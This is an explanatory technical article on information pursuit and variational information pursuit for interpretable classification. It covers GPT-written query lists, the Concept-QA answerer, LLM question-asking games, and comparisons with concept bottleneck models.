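# René Vidal on information pursuit with language and vision models: machine-written questions, machine-given answers

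## Classifying an image by asking questions

Information pursuit (IP) classifies an image, or any other input, by asking a short series of questions about it and predicting the label from the answers alone. In *Bootstrapping Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Vision Models*, a 2024 paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Aditya Chattopadhyay, Kwan Ho Ryan Chan and René Vidal set out to make the method work on ordinary image datasets, for which nobody has written the questions or recorded the answers. Chattopadhyay, of Johns Hopkins University, and Chan, of the University of Pennsylvania, contributed equally. Vidal, the senior author, is a professor of engineering and radiology at Pennsylvania.

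Donald Geman and Bruno Jedynak introduced IP in 1996 to track roads in satellite images. Geman, Vidal and their co-authors revived it in 2022 to build classifiers that people can understand, and in 2023 they found a much faster way to run it. The 2024 paper builds on both the 2022 and 2023 work.

### The case against explaining afterwards

In their ICLR slides, Chattopadhyay, Chan and Vidal begin with the example of a black-box network that takes in a brain MRI and outputs a 98.6% probability that the patient has Alzheimer's disease. They want a model that also gives a reason, for instance that a certain region is abnormally dilated.

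The common way to explain a trained network's output is post hoc, by leaving the network unchanged and computing how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. This produces a map of importance scores. Chattopadhyay, Sulam and Vidal (2025) acknowledge in *Foundations of Interpretable AI*, a tutorial at the computer vision conference CVPR, that this method requires no retraining and loses no accuracy. But they object that the scores may not reflect what the network actually computed, and that even correct scores may mean little to a doctor.

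*Interpretable by Design* (Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues, 2022) supports the first half of that complaint mostly with other people's experiments. It cites Adebayo and colleagues, who found that several popular explanation methods behave much like edge detectors and are insensitive to the parameters of the network they are supposed to explain. This is strong evidence against those methods, but it does not establish the unqualified claim in the ICLR slides that post hoc methods fail to give faithful explanations, because that claim also covers methods Adebayo and colleagues never tested.

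The 2022 paper also tests how accurately a separate probabilistic model can guess an image's label from small patches alone. For each image of a handwritten digit, the authors gave the model either the patches IP had selected or an equal number that a post hoc method had ranked highest. IP's patches gave 96.8% accuracy, against 88.0% for DeepSHAP, the best post hoc method. On pictures of clothing, DeepSHAP did better, 88.4% to 85.6%. The test favors IP, though, because IP picks patches to make the label guessable, while DeepSHAP tries to describe a different network, which may have relied on other pixels.

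Vidal has made this argument in talks for years. According to the abstract of a 2022 seminar, *Explainable AI via Semantic Information Pursuit*, there is "no clear methodology" for building algorithms whose predictions people can readily understand, and Vidal proposed one modelled on the game of 20 questions. Vidal gave a plenary lecture with the same title and nearly the same abstract in 2023, and in a 2026 seminar, *Engineering Interpretable and Faithful AI Systems*, still presented IP as a replacement for opaque reasoning. According to the 2022 abstract, the result should be understandable "by construction" because the user specifies the questions, but the 2024 paper drops that condition.

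A model of this kind is *interpretable by design*, meaning that it computes its prediction only from quantities a user can understand. The classifier in IP receives only the answers to the questions, so nothing else about the image can influence its prediction.

### Queries, histories and information

A *query* is a question about the input whose meaning the user understands, such as whether the bird in the picture has a yellow belly. The *query set* $Q$ is the list of questions the system may ask for a given task. The answer to a query $q$ about an image $X$ is written $q(X)$, and $Y$ is the label to predict.

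The *history* consists of the questions asked so far and their answers. Formally, it is the set of all images that would have given the same answers to those questions. After one "yes" to the yellow-belly question, the history is the set of all pictures of yellow-bellied birds. The probabilities of the species within that set are the system's current belief, or posterior.

The theory assumes that $Q$ is *sufficient*, meaning that any two images with the same answers to every query in $Q$ also have the same label probabilities. Someone who knew all the answers would therefore learn nothing more about the label by looking at the image.

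One would like the shortest series of questions, on average, that still settles the label. Finding it is NP-complete, which in practice rules out an exact solution for any query set of interesting size. IP is the greedy substitute. It takes the single most informative question, looks at the answer, and then takes whichever question is most informative given that answer:

$$q_1 = \arg\max_{q \in Q} I(q(X);Y), \qquad q_{k+1} = \arg\max_{q \in Q} I(q(X);Y \mid \text{history after } k \text{ answers}).$$

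$I$ stands for mutual information, the average amount by which the answer reduces uncertainty about the label. Suppose the picture shows one of eight equally likely animals. Identifying it takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If the answer to a question is "yes" for four of the animals and "no" for the other four, four candidates always remain. That leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so the question provides 1 bit of information. A question that splits the animals two and six leaves 1 bit of uncertainty a quarter of the time and $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits the rest. That averages 2.19 bits, so the question provides only 0.81.

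A question can divide the pictures evenly and still carry no information about the animal. "Is it dark?" would do this if half the photographs of every species were taken at night. The information a question provides also depends on the earlier answers. "Does it have fur?" may provide a full bit of information at the start, but it provides none once earlier answers have established that the animal is a mammal, if all the mammals on the list are furry.

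It is hard to say in general how many more questions the greedy rule needs than the ideal series. Chattopadhyay and colleagues proved in 2022 that IP needs at most one more question than the optimum on average, but only when $Q$ contains every yes/no question whose answer is determined by the label. A query set that people can understand contains only a tiny part of those questions, and they left open how well IP does with such sets.

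### One bird, nine questions

The 2022 paper traces the classification of a photograph of a Great Crested Flycatcher from start to finish. The dataset, CUB, has 200 bird species and 312 yes/no attributes, each of which becomes a query. The first question is the same for every photograph because there are no earlier answers to base it on. After five questions, the system has established that the bird has a perching shape, an all-purpose beak and a yellow belly, but neither a yellow throat nor yellow upperparts. Four species remain plausible. The sixth question is whether the breast is black, and the answer rules out the Green Jay and Scott's Oriole. The seventh is about the colour of the back, which is greyish in the Tropical Kingbird and buff in the flycatcher. After nine questions, the posterior probability of the correct species is 99%.

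Those nine questions and their answers are the entire explanation. A reader can also see which answer affected the prediction most from how the probabilities changed after each one.

Across the dataset, the system needed an average of 14.7 questions per bird and named the right species 76.7% of the time. Answering all 312 questions would have raised accuracy only to 76.8%. The best black-box network the authors cite, working directly from the image, reached 82.7%. The six-point gap suggests that the theory's assumption of sufficiency did not hold in practice, because either the 312 attributes miss something that distinguishes the species or the system answered some questions wrongly.

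### Why the 2022 version was slow

Applying the greedy rule requires knowing how answers and labels are jointly distributed among the images that match the history. Counting examples can estimate this for the first few questions, but then too few matching images remain. CUB has 11,788 photographs, and thirteen answers that each halve the remaining set would leave only one or two. Ordinary decision trees have the same problem.

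The authors' remedy was a generative model, which learns the joint distribution of all the answers and the label and can then supply probabilities for combinations that the data barely contain. Earlier uses of IP had assumed that the answers are independent of one another once the label is known. For birds this is a poor assumption, because a dim photograph will disturb many answers at once. The 2022 version added a hidden variable $z$ to absorb such shared influences:

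$$p(\text{all answers}, z, y) = p(y)\,p(z) \prod_{q \in Q} p(q(x) \mid z, y).$$

This model was fitted with a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network that learns hidden variables. At every step, the system had to use a random-walk procedure called Langevin sampling to draw many values of $z$ compatible with the history. It then had to average the model's predictions over those values and compute the mutual information of every query in the set.

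On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, one such step took about 47 seconds. Classifying a digit took 5.2 questions on average, so classifying the 10,000 test images one at a time would take about four weeks.

### Learning to pick the next question

All of that machinery served to find the best next question. In *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed training a network to choose that question directly. Variational information pursuit (V-IP) uses two networks. The *querier* $g$ takes a history and returns a query, and the *predictor* $f$ takes a history and returns a probability for each label.

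Training goes as follows. Draw an image from the training set, draw a number $k$ between zero and the size of $Q$, and pick $k$ queries at random. Their answers form a random history $S$. The querier receives it as a list of fixed length with the unasked questions blanked out, scores every query, and the highest score wins. The answer to the winning query joins the history, and the predictor guesses the label from the enlarged history. Both networks then adjust their weights to reduce

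$$\mathbb{E}_{X,S}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid X)\,\|\,\hat P(Y \mid q(X), S)\big)\right], \qquad q = g(S).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the predicted label probabilities are from the true ones given the whole image, and is zero only when the two agree. In practice, this amounts to the usual cross-entropy loss on the correct label.

Nothing in the formula mentions the information a question carries, yet minimising it gives back the IP rule. Fix a history $s$. With the best possible predictor, the remaining loss is the information about the label that is still in the image after the new answer, $I(X;Y \mid q(X), s)$. Because the answer is itself computed from the image, the information about the label that the image holds, given $s$, splits in two:

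$$\text{total in the image} = \text{part the answer reveals} + \text{part still unrevealed}.$$

The left side does not depend on the choice of question, so the question that minimises the unrevealed part also maximises the revealed part, $I(q(X);Y \mid s)$, which is IP's criterion. With the eight animals, and pictures clear enough to identify the species, the total is 3 bits. The even split leaves 2 bits unexplained and the uneven split leaves 2.19, so a querier that minimises the loss will choose the even split.

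The proof concerns ideal functions and requires that every history the system could meet in use has some chance of appearing in training. Random sampling meets that requirement, but it spends most of the training on combinations of questions that no good querier would choose. The authors therefore follow it with a second phase in which the current querier generates the histories.

Real networks only approximate the optimum, so V-IP has to be tested against the older method. The 2023 paper scores both by the area under the curve of accuracy against number of questions. V-IP scored slightly lower on birds (0.716 against 0.736), news headlines and MNIST, and higher on two other image sets. Each step on MNIST took 0.11 seconds, about 400 times faster than with the older method. The authors expected a generative model to still do better where data are scarce, and it did, by a small margin, on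 two medical datasets with about 500 training cases each.

The system also needs a rule for when to stop. It can stop when the posterior is peaked, meaning that the probability of the most likely label passes a set threshold such as 99%. This suits tasks in which the input practically determines the label. In other tasks, such as diagnosing a patient whose symptoms fit two diseases, the probability may never reach the threshold. For these tasks, Chattopadhyay and colleagues stop when the posterior is stable, even if two labels remain plausible. The posterior is stable when the entropy of the label probabilities has fallen by less than a small set amount for several questions in a row.

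### Who writes the questions, and who answers them

*Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit*, a 2023 paper on constructing query sets, divides an IP system into four parts: the set of queries, a way of selecting among them, a way of answering them, and a classifier. V-IP supplies the selection method and the classifier, but people still had to write the queries and label training images with the answers so that a network could learn to answer them for new images.

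Labeling CUB's 11,788 photographs for 312 attributes took almost 3.7 million answers, but these were too noisy to use directly. The 2022 paper replaced them with a majority vote within each species, so that if more than half the pictures of a species showed black wings, every picture of it counted as having black wings. A "yes" in the training data may therefore be wrong for the bird in the photograph. Most image datasets have no such annotations, and a network trained on one list of questions cannot answer new ones.

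The 2022 paper raised the possibility of having a visual question-answering system supply the answers, but noted that this would require much more complex generative models. V-IP removed the need for a generative model. In 2024, Chattopadhyay and colleagues could therefore take their questions from the language model GPT and train a small network to answer them using GPT and CLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase fits an image.

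## Questions from GPT, answers from Concept-QA

### Where the questions come from

Chattopadhyay and colleagues took the questions for the 2024 paper from research on concept bottleneck models, which score an image on a list of concepts and predict the label from those scores. Like IP, these models need a list of phrases that describe the classes. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-3 write these lists for five image datasets in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023). Chattopadhyay and colleagues turned each phrase into a query by asking whether the concept is present in the image.

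Oikarinen and colleagues gave GPT-3 three prompts for every class, asking for the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses (the broader categories it belongs to). The features prompt began with example lists for "goldfish" and "beerglass". For "scuba diver", GPT-3 listed a person wearing a mask and breathing apparatus, a wet suit, flippers and a diving tank. They ran each prompt twice and pooled the results. For the bird dataset CUB, they used only the features prompt.

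They then pruned the lists with five filters. In one run for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, GPT-3 produced 177 concepts and the filters left 142:

| Reason for removal | Number removed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than 30 characters | 3 | "feline features (e.g., whiskers, ears)" |
| Too similar to a class name | 10 | "a cat", "cars", "animal" |
| Too similar to another concept | 10 | "4 wheels", "the ocean" |
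| Low CLIP scores on the training images | 7 | "legs", "passengers" |
| Poorly represented by the concept bottleneck model itself | 5 | "a wheel", "a house" |

Some of these removals are odd. "Legs" was removed as absent from the pictures, yet CIFAR-10 has many pictures of deer and horses. "Animal" was removed for being too close to "dog", although it would make an excellent opening question for IP. Six of the ten classes are animals, so the answer carries 0.97 bits, close to the 1-bit maximum for a yes/no question. The CIFAR-10 list in the 2024 paper does include "a living thing", which splits the classes the same way.

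That list has 128 queries. The list for CUB, a bird dataset, has 208, and the list for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, has 4,523. Some queries are poor questions to ask about a photograph. For example, the CUB list includes "fast, erratic flight patterns", which a still picture can't show.

The lists also vary from run to run. When Oikarinen and colleagues regenerated theirs for ImageNet, they got 4,380 concepts, and their model's accuracy barely changed (71.89% against 71.95%), but the explanations for the same pictures relied on partly different concepts. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) and *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still reuse the group's prompts and filters.

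In an earlier preprint from Vidal's group, *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* (August 2023), Chan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues generated their own lists with a single prompt asking for a class's visual attributes. They argued that IP needs no pruning because it ignores useless questions. If a concept never appears in the dataset, the answer is always the same and carries no information. An exact duplicate of an earlier question carries none either. With 200 equally likely species, "Is it a Blue Jay?" provides only about 0.05 bits.

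The argument about class names holds only at the start. Once two species remain, "Is it a Blue Jay?" provides a full bit, so IP is likely to select it. The explanation would then end by naming the answer, which the filter for class names is meant to prevent. The 2024 paper uses only the pruned lists.

### Why a score makes a poor answer

The preprint used CLIP's scores directly as the answers. CLIP turns an image and a phrase into vectors of length one. The dot product of the two vectors is the CLIP score, which is higher when the phrase fits the image better. Chan and colleagues subtracted the average score over all pairs of training images and phrases, divided by the standard deviation, and gave V-IP the result. This required no annotation or further training.

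The 2024 paper rejects this approach, using a photograph of a bison from ImageNet as its main example. A V-IP system trained on CLIP scores first asks whether an ingredients label is present, and the answer is −1.35. It then asks about dorsal fins, and its last question is about shrimp. After eleven questions, the system has narrowed the possibilities to a bison, a bighorn sheep or an Arabian camel.

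Chattopadhyay and colleagues explain the problem in terms of the history, the set of all images that would have given the same answers. They call a history interpretable only if a user, shown any image, can tell whether it belongs to that set. A user can do this if the system asks "Is it a mammal?" and the answer is "yes", but cannot tell by looking at a picture whether its score for "ingredients label" would be −1.35. The user therefore does not know what the system has learned from the first answer, and cannot see why the system should ask about dorsal fins next.

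The shrimp question may still have been useful to the querier, because training rewards any question whose answers help separate the remaining classes. If photographs of bison happen to score slightly lower for "shrimp" than photographs of camels, perhaps because of the background, the question is informative. But the reason has nothing to do with shrimp, so the question's wording misleads the reader.

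A score of −1.35 means that an ingredients label fits this picture much worse than the average phrase fits the average picture, but this is too vague to show how the number affected the prediction. In an example from the preprint, the system mistook an airplane for a ship, partly because "a nest" had a score of 0.19. The researchers changed this to −1 by hand, and the prediction became "airplane". Nothing in the picture shows that −1 is the right value, rather than −0.5 or −2. With yes/no answers, the correction would have been "no".

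Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried the obvious fix, counting every score above zero as a "yes", but found that too many of the answers were wrong. Part of the reason may be that the standardisation uses one average for all phrases, so a phrase that scores fairly high with almost any picture will get a "yes" almost every time.

### Training targets without annotators

Their own solution is Concept-QA, the small network that answers each question with yes or no. Training it requires a target answer for every concept in every training image. They built these targets, called pseudo-labels, using GPT and CLIP. GPT can describe what tigers generally look like, but it isn't given the photograph. CLIP's scores are based on the photograph itself but are noisy.

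The procedure starts with the class labels, which every training image already has. For each class and each concept, the authors ask GPT whether the concept is salient for recognising the class, allowing the answers "yes", "no" or "depends". They used GPT-3.5 for most datasets but GPT-4 for CUB, because GPT-3.5 did poorly on bird species.

If GPT answers "no", the pseudo-label is 0 for every image of that class. If it answers "yes" or "depends", the CLIP score decides. The authors rescale the scores separately for each image, so that the best-fitting concept on the list gets 1 and the worst-fitting gets 0. Write $s(x,C)$ for the CLIP score of image $x$ and concept $C$, and let $G(C,y)$ be 0 if GPT rejects the concept for class $y$ and 1 otherwise. The pseudo-label is then

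$$\hat P(C=1 \mid x,y) = G(C,y)\cdot\frac{s(x,C)-s_{\min}(x)}{s_{\max}(x)-s_{\min}(x)}.$$

In an example with invented numbers, a photograph of a tiger has CLIP scores from 0.12 for the worst-fitting concept to 0.30 for the best. GPT labels "stripes" as true of tigers, and the photograph's score for stripes is 0.28, so the pseudo-label is $(0.28-0.12)/(0.30-0.12) \approx 0.89$. GPT labels "white" as "depends", because a few tigers are white. The tiger in this photograph is orange, and its score for "white" is 0.15, which gives a pseudo-label of 0.17. The score for "a garment" is 0.21, which would give 0.5, but GPT labels this concept as false of tigers, so the pseudo-label is 0 whatever the score.

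The rule assumes that the object named by the label dominates the picture. If a circus trainer in a red jacket stands beside the tiger, the target for "a garment" is still 0, which is wrong. The 2022 system also took answers from the class, so every bird of a species got the same ones. The new scheme uses the class only to rule concepts out and takes the remaining answers from the image.

### What Concept-QA learns

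Concept-QA itself never receives the class label. If it did, the method would be circular, since the system would need to know the label in order to answer the questions that lead to it. The network's only inputs are CLIP's vector for the image and CLIP's vector for the concept. From these it computes $P_w(C=1 \mid x)$, its estimate of the probability that the concept is present, where $w$ stands for the network's weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

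$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\Big[\hat P(C=1\mid X,Y)\log P_w(C=1\mid X) + \hat P(C=0\mid X,Y)\log P_w(C=0\mid X)\Big],$$

summed over all concepts on the list. This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, except that the targets can be fractions such as 0.89.

The label still influences the answers through the targets. A loss of this kind is lowest when the output equals the average target over all the labels the image might have. The CLIP part of the pseudo-label does not depend on the label, so the best possible output is a product:

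$$\text{rescaled CLIP score} \times \text{probability that GPT accepts the concept for this image's class}.$$

A blurred photograph might have the same CLIP scores as the tiger but leave a 60% chance that the animal is a lion, for which GPT's answer on stripes is "no". The best output for "stripes" would then fall from 0.89 to $0.4 \times 0.89 \approx 0.36$. With a cut-off of 0.4, the answer would change from "yes" to "no", although stripes fit the picture as well as before. A well-trained Concept-QA therefore has to infer the class to answer the question. This helps when the inferred class is right and GPT's answers about that class are sound, but it also means that the answer doesn't depend only on what is visible.

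The cut-off turns the output into a yes or no. The main text of the 2024 paper gives it as 0.5 for the two CIFAR datasets and 0.4 for the others, including ImageNet, but the appendix has a setting for ImageNet that works out to 0.5.

The network has five layers, which reduce the 1,024 numbers in the combined image and concept vectors to 512, 256, 128, 64 and finally one. It has about 700,000 parameters, including more than half a million weights ($1{,}024 \times 512$) in the first layer alone. The paper's figure of 70,000 cannot be right and is probably missing a zero. The error hardly affects the computation required, because CLIP brings the whole system to about 150 million parameters.

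After training Concept-QA, the researchers freeze it and train V-IP's querier and predictor on its answers. Because Concept-QA takes the concept as an input, a single network can answer every question on a dataset's list. It could in principle also take a phrase not on the list, though they trained a separate Concept-QA for each dataset.

### The cost of an answer

A general visual question-answering model could have answered the questions instead. Vidal and his coauthors compared Concept-QA with one such model, BLIP2, which has about 4.1 billion parameters and takes a picture and a question in ordinary language. BLIP2 took 1.52 seconds per answer, while Concept-QA took 0.04 seconds.

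The gap widens during training because V-IP needs fresh answers on every pass through the images. One pass over ImageNet would have taken about 4,128 hours on a single graphics processor with BLIP2, and took about half an hour with Concept-QA. Training ran for 700 passes, so BLIP2 would have needed nearly 2.9 million hours. The ratio per pass is far greater than the 38-fold difference per answer, probably in large part because the CLIP vectors are stored. The code published by Chattopadhyay, Chan and Vidal computes the vectors for ImageNet's pictures once and saves them, so only the small network has to run on each pass.

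Another option was to use a large model only once, to produce the training targets. For ImageNet's 1.2 million training images and 4,523 concepts, that means more than five billion answers. The paper estimates 37,344 GPU hours for InstructBLIP, a relative of BLIP2, and 600 for its own method. Its method takes less time because GPT judges each concept once per class instead of once per image. Most of the 600 hours is spent waiting for GPT, which took a minute or two for each batch of 200 concepts.

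The advantage disappears when a dataset has many classes and few pictures. For CUB, which has 200 species and about 6,000 training photographs, GPT and CLIP took 20 hours, while InstructBLIP would have taken 6. The authors still had reason to prefer their own targets, because the general models answered questions about birds poorly.

### Language models as answerers

The group also applied IP to text, where a language model can read the input and answer the questions itself. *IP-CRR* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies written reports on chest X-rays, deciding for example whether a report indicates an enlarged heart. To get the questions, the researchers had a language model extract some 590,000 short findings from more than 220,000 reports. They then grouped similar findings and kept one from each group, which left 520, such as "increased bibasilar opacities".

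For each finding, the language model Flan-T5-large reads the report and answers "yes", "no" or "unknown". "Unknown" is necessary because a report may not mention the heart, even though the X-ray shows it. V-IP then chooses among the 520 questions as before.

With all the answers available, IP-CRR did better than a concept bottleneck model on all six diagnostic tasks. For calcification of the aorta, its average precision (maximum 1) was 0.578, compared with 0.345 for the bottleneck model. But CXR-BERT, an opaque medical language model that was fully fine-tuned, reached 0.992 on that task and also beat IP-CRR on the other five.

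Flan-T5 did badly when Ge and colleagues asked it for the diagnosis directly. Its average precision for an enlarged heart was 0.380, while IP-CRR reached 0.892 using Flan-T5's answers to smaller questions. However, IP-CRR was trained on 132,000 labelled reports and Flan-T5 had no extra training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of asking smaller questions. Ge and colleagues did not measure how often Flan-T5's answers were correct.

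In *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, Chan, Ge and colleagues (2025) use language models both to ask and to answer the questions. In their version of 20 questions, one model answers questions about a secret animal and the other tries to identify it from a list of twenty. Without a trained querier, the uncertainty after each possible answer has to be estimated from the guessing model's own probabilities, which are unreliable. The uncertainty computed from them stayed almost flat as the game went on, when it should have fallen.

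The authors therefore measure uncertainty by counting candidates. Using 100 practice cases, they set a threshold so that the animals whose probability exceeds it include the right one about 90% of the time. The animals above the threshold form the *prediction set* $\mathcal{C}$. A theorem by Correia and colleagues links its size to the entropy $H$, the remaining uncertainty about the animal:

$$H(Y \mid \text{answers}) \le \lambda + c\,\log \mathbb{E}\,|\mathcal{C}|,$$

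where $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that do not depend on the question. A question that leaves a smaller set on average puts a lower ceiling on the uncertainty, so the system asks the question with the smallest expected set. The 90% holds on average over many random series of questions, and need not hold for the series in a particular game.

When the language model Llama-3.1-8B played both roles and made up its own questions, the method identified the animal in 83% of games with free-sentence answers and 37% with only "yes" or "no" answers. The ordinary entropy rule reached 65% and 31%. Free sentences carry more information, but they don't fit well with the 2024 argument for yes/no answers. A reader can easily tell which animals fit the answer "The animal has a long trunk", but the formal history contains only inputs that would have produced exactly that answer, and a language model may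 word the same fact in many ways.

In the second test, which was medical, one model played a doctor who had to answer a multiple-choice exam question, and another played the patient. The patient often answered "unknown" to questions from a general list, so the researchers turned each fact in the patient's file into a question and let the doctor choose among those. Every question therefore had an answer, which real doctors cannot count on. The new method was more accurate than the entropy rule in internal medicine and paediatrics and about equal in neurology, where only 36 cases were available for setting the threshold.

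It also failed in some of the animal games. With two other language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3-small, and no fixed list of questions, it did no better than asking the model what to ask next. Those models often guessed the animal within a few turns by asking questions such as "Is the animal a dolphin?" After a "yes" to that, no uncertainty remained in the practice cases. The threshold rose to nearly 1, and the size of the prediction set no longer helped in choosing a question.

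## Comparison with concept bottleneck models

Like V-IP, a concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts the label from concepts alone, but it scores every concept for every image and combines the scores in one step. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One of their models rates ten clinical signs in a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and uses the ratings to predict how severe the arthritis is. Another identifies the birds in CUB from their attributes.

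The first stage, $g$, turns an image $x$ into concept scores, and the second, $h$, turns the scores into a label. In the version that *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes, both stages train together to reduce the average of

$$\mathcal{L}\big(h(g(x)),\,y\big) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}\big(g(x)_i,\,c_i\big).$$

The first term penalises wrong labels, the second penalises wrong concept scores, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Because $c_i$ is the correct answer for concept $i$, someone has to label every training image for all $K$ concepts. V-IP needed the same kind of labelling until Chan and colleagues used CLIP's scores as answers in their 2023 preprint.

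### CBMs without hand labels

Oikarinen and colleagues made their GPT-3 concept lists for a model called Label-free CBM. It starts from an ordinary trained image network, the backbone, which turns a picture into a vector. CLIP scores every training image for every concept. A new layer on top of the backbone then learns to produce one number per concept that rises and falls across the training images with CLIP's score for that concept. The final layer is linear, and a penalty during training drives most of its weights to zero, leaving 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

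Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) proposed a more direct method, LaBo, in *Language in a Bottle*. They had GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class, cut the sentences into short phrases and deleted the class names. An algorithm then picks 50 phrases per class, favouring those that fit few other classes and that together cover different aspects of the class. CLIP's scores for these phrases go into a linear layer, whose weights for each class start higher for the phrases GPT-3 wrote about that class.

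That head start helps most when data are scarce. With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.35% accuracy over eleven datasets, against 51.69% for a linear classifier working directly on CLIP's image vectors. With all the training images, the linear classifier did better, 87.38% to 85.72%.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) says that methods requiring only the class names have made CBMs much more widely usable. It adds that a CBM should ideally also accept concepts that experts choose for the task.

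### What a user can check and correct

In Label-free CBM, the score of class $k$ is a weighted sum of the concept scores:

$$\text{score}_k = b_k + \sum_j W_{kj}\, c_j(x).$$

Each product $W_{kj}\,c_j(x)$ is the contribution of one concept, and the explanation lists the largest ones. For a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, "a red head" contributes the most, and the absence of "a rosy breast" also supports the classification. The weights are the same for every image, so a user can inspect the rule for a class before seeing any image of it.

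Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this kind of explanation static, and they call V-IP's series of answers, with its changing probabilities, "progressive and transparent". V-IP does show all the evidence it uses, but its predictor is a neural network, and the explanation doesn't show why a "yes" raised one label's probability and lowered another's. In the 2023 preprint, the querier and predictor together have nearly 3 million parameters for CIFAR-10 and over 41 million for ImageNet. A CBM shows both the evidence and the rule for weighing it.

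Both kinds of model let a user correct a wrong concept. Label-free CBM misclassified a strainer as a poke bonnet, a type of hat, because its score for the concept "a hat" was 2.70. Setting that score to zero gave the right label. The effect of such an edit is easy to predict, because each class's score changes by 2.70 times its weight on that concept.

In the preprint's airplane example, "a nest" was the third of six questions, and Chan and colleagues corrected its answer but left the other five questions unchanged. In a fresh run, the querier would use the corrected answer to choose its fourth question, so the questions from that point on might differ. A user can therefore correct V-IP while it is still gathering evidence, but cannot predict the effect.

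A CBM also allows a more lasting repair. Label-free CBM had labelled a hamper as a shopping basket, although its concept scores looked right. Oikarinen and colleagues raised the weight of "made of rope or string" for hampers and lowered it for shopping baskets. Five such edits corrected 38 predictions on ImageNet's validation images and introduced 17 errors, raising accuracy from 71.98% to 72.02%. The gain is tiny, but the edits changed only ten of 4.5 million weights. V-IP can't be edited this way because it has no single weight that links a concept to a class.

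*Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes an earlier extension of CBMs that, like V-IP, chooses concepts one at a time, using a policy to decide which ones to have labelled for a given prediction. V-IP differs in that it makes every prediction this way.

### The head-to-head results

The 2024 paper discusses CBMs but runs none as a baseline. The direct comparisons come from the preprint, in which V-IP used raw CLIP scores as answers:

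| Dataset | V-IP questions | V-IP accuracy | Label-free CBM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 94.11% | 86.40% |
| ImageNet | 45 | 67.11% | 71.95% |
| CUB | not stated | 63.55% | 74.31% |

On CIFAR-10, V-IP reached 86.84% with only five questions. Chan and colleagues attribute the losses to CLIP, whose scores are noisy and miss the fine details that distinguish birds.

These figures reflect more than the difference between two ways of explaining a prediction. V-IP used a nonlinear predictor and the preprint's own unfiltered concept lists, while the CBM used a linear predictor and different lists. The difference in backbones probably matters most. V-IP used CLIP's ViT-B/16 image encoder throughout. Chan and colleagues took the CBM's figures from Oikarinen and colleagues, who had used CLIP's weaker RN50 encoder for CIFAR-10 and networks trained on CUB and ImageNet for those two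 datasets. V-IP did better where it had the stronger encoder and worse where the CBM's backbone had already been trained on the task.

The preprint contains a test of how much the encoder matters. With RN50, V-IP reached 79% on CIFAR-10 after 15 questions, below the CBM's 86.40%. With ViT-L/14, the largest encoder tested, it reached 96%.

Chan and colleagues also trained Label-free CBM on their unfiltered CIFAR-10 list. It reached 92% accuracy with 80 concepts, while V-IP levelled off at about 95% with 25 questions. Oikarinen and colleagues had got 87.50% even without limiting the number of weights, so the new run may have used a stronger backbone. If so, V-IP's real advantage is closer to three points than to eight.

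The numbers of concepts are also hard to compare. When V-IP uses thirty questions, its prediction among all ten classes depends only on those. A count of thirty concepts for a CBM covers only the concepts with non-zero weights for one class, and the other nine classes have their own. A reader needs both classes' sets to see why a CBM predicted "cat" rather than "dog", so the usual comparison understates V-IP's advantage on this point.

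The test against LaBo was better controlled because both methods used the same phrases, CLIP scores and encoder. On flowers, aircraft and human actions, V-IP needed only 2% to 5% as many queries as LaBo for comparable accuracy. The predictors still differed, and the ratio depends heavily on what counts as comparable. Yang and colleagues found that cutting LaBo from 50 concepts per class to five lowered its average accuracy only from 85.71% to 83.83%, so accepting a loss of about two points can reduce its concept count tenfold. LaBo's default for 102 kinds of flower is 5,100 concepts, and if the ratio is measured against that default, V-IP would still need 102 to 255 questions per flower.

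### Does V-IP need filtered lists?

The preprint's case against filtering, that IP never selects a useless question, breaks down for class names once only two candidates remain. It can break down even sooner. For a question that names one of $n$ equally likely classes, the information is

$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-1}{n}\log_2(n-1).$$

A reliable yes-or-no question about one species' name provides 0.045 bits when 200 species are equally likely, 0.47 when ten are left and 0.81 when four are left. With four left, asking about an attribute that divides them evenly provides only 0.53 bits if the system gets that attribute wrong 10% of the time, so asking about a species' name is the better choice.

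The argument about duplicates assumes that two similar questions always get the same answer. If the answers contain errors, asking again is useful. When two classes are equally likely and only one has a certain feature, an answer about that feature that is wrong 20% of the time provides 0.28 bits. A reworded version of the question with independent errors provides another 0.18 bits, four times as much as the class-name question did at the start. CLIP's scores add to the problem because two phrases almost never get identical scores. Even a concept that appears in none of the pictures gets a score that varies from picture to picture.

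Chan and colleagues report that V-IP reached similar accuracy with filtered and unfiltered lists. Label-free CBM, however, filters concepts to make its explanations informative and to save memory, not to raise accuracy. It scored 86.56% on CIFAR-10 with no filters and 86.26% with all of them, but the unfiltered model's three largest weights for "automobile" belonged to "cars", "car" and "a car", which explains nothing. Memory limits also kept Oikarinen and colleagues from training on all 9,087 unfiltered ImageNet concepts. The preprint reports one clear failure of accuracy without filters, on CUB, where Label-free CBM generalised poorly and V-IP reached 65% with 50 questions.

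So V-IP doesn't need a filter if the only goal is an accurate prediction, but it still needs one to keep class names and repetitions out of the explanation.

### Accuracy and length with Concept-QA

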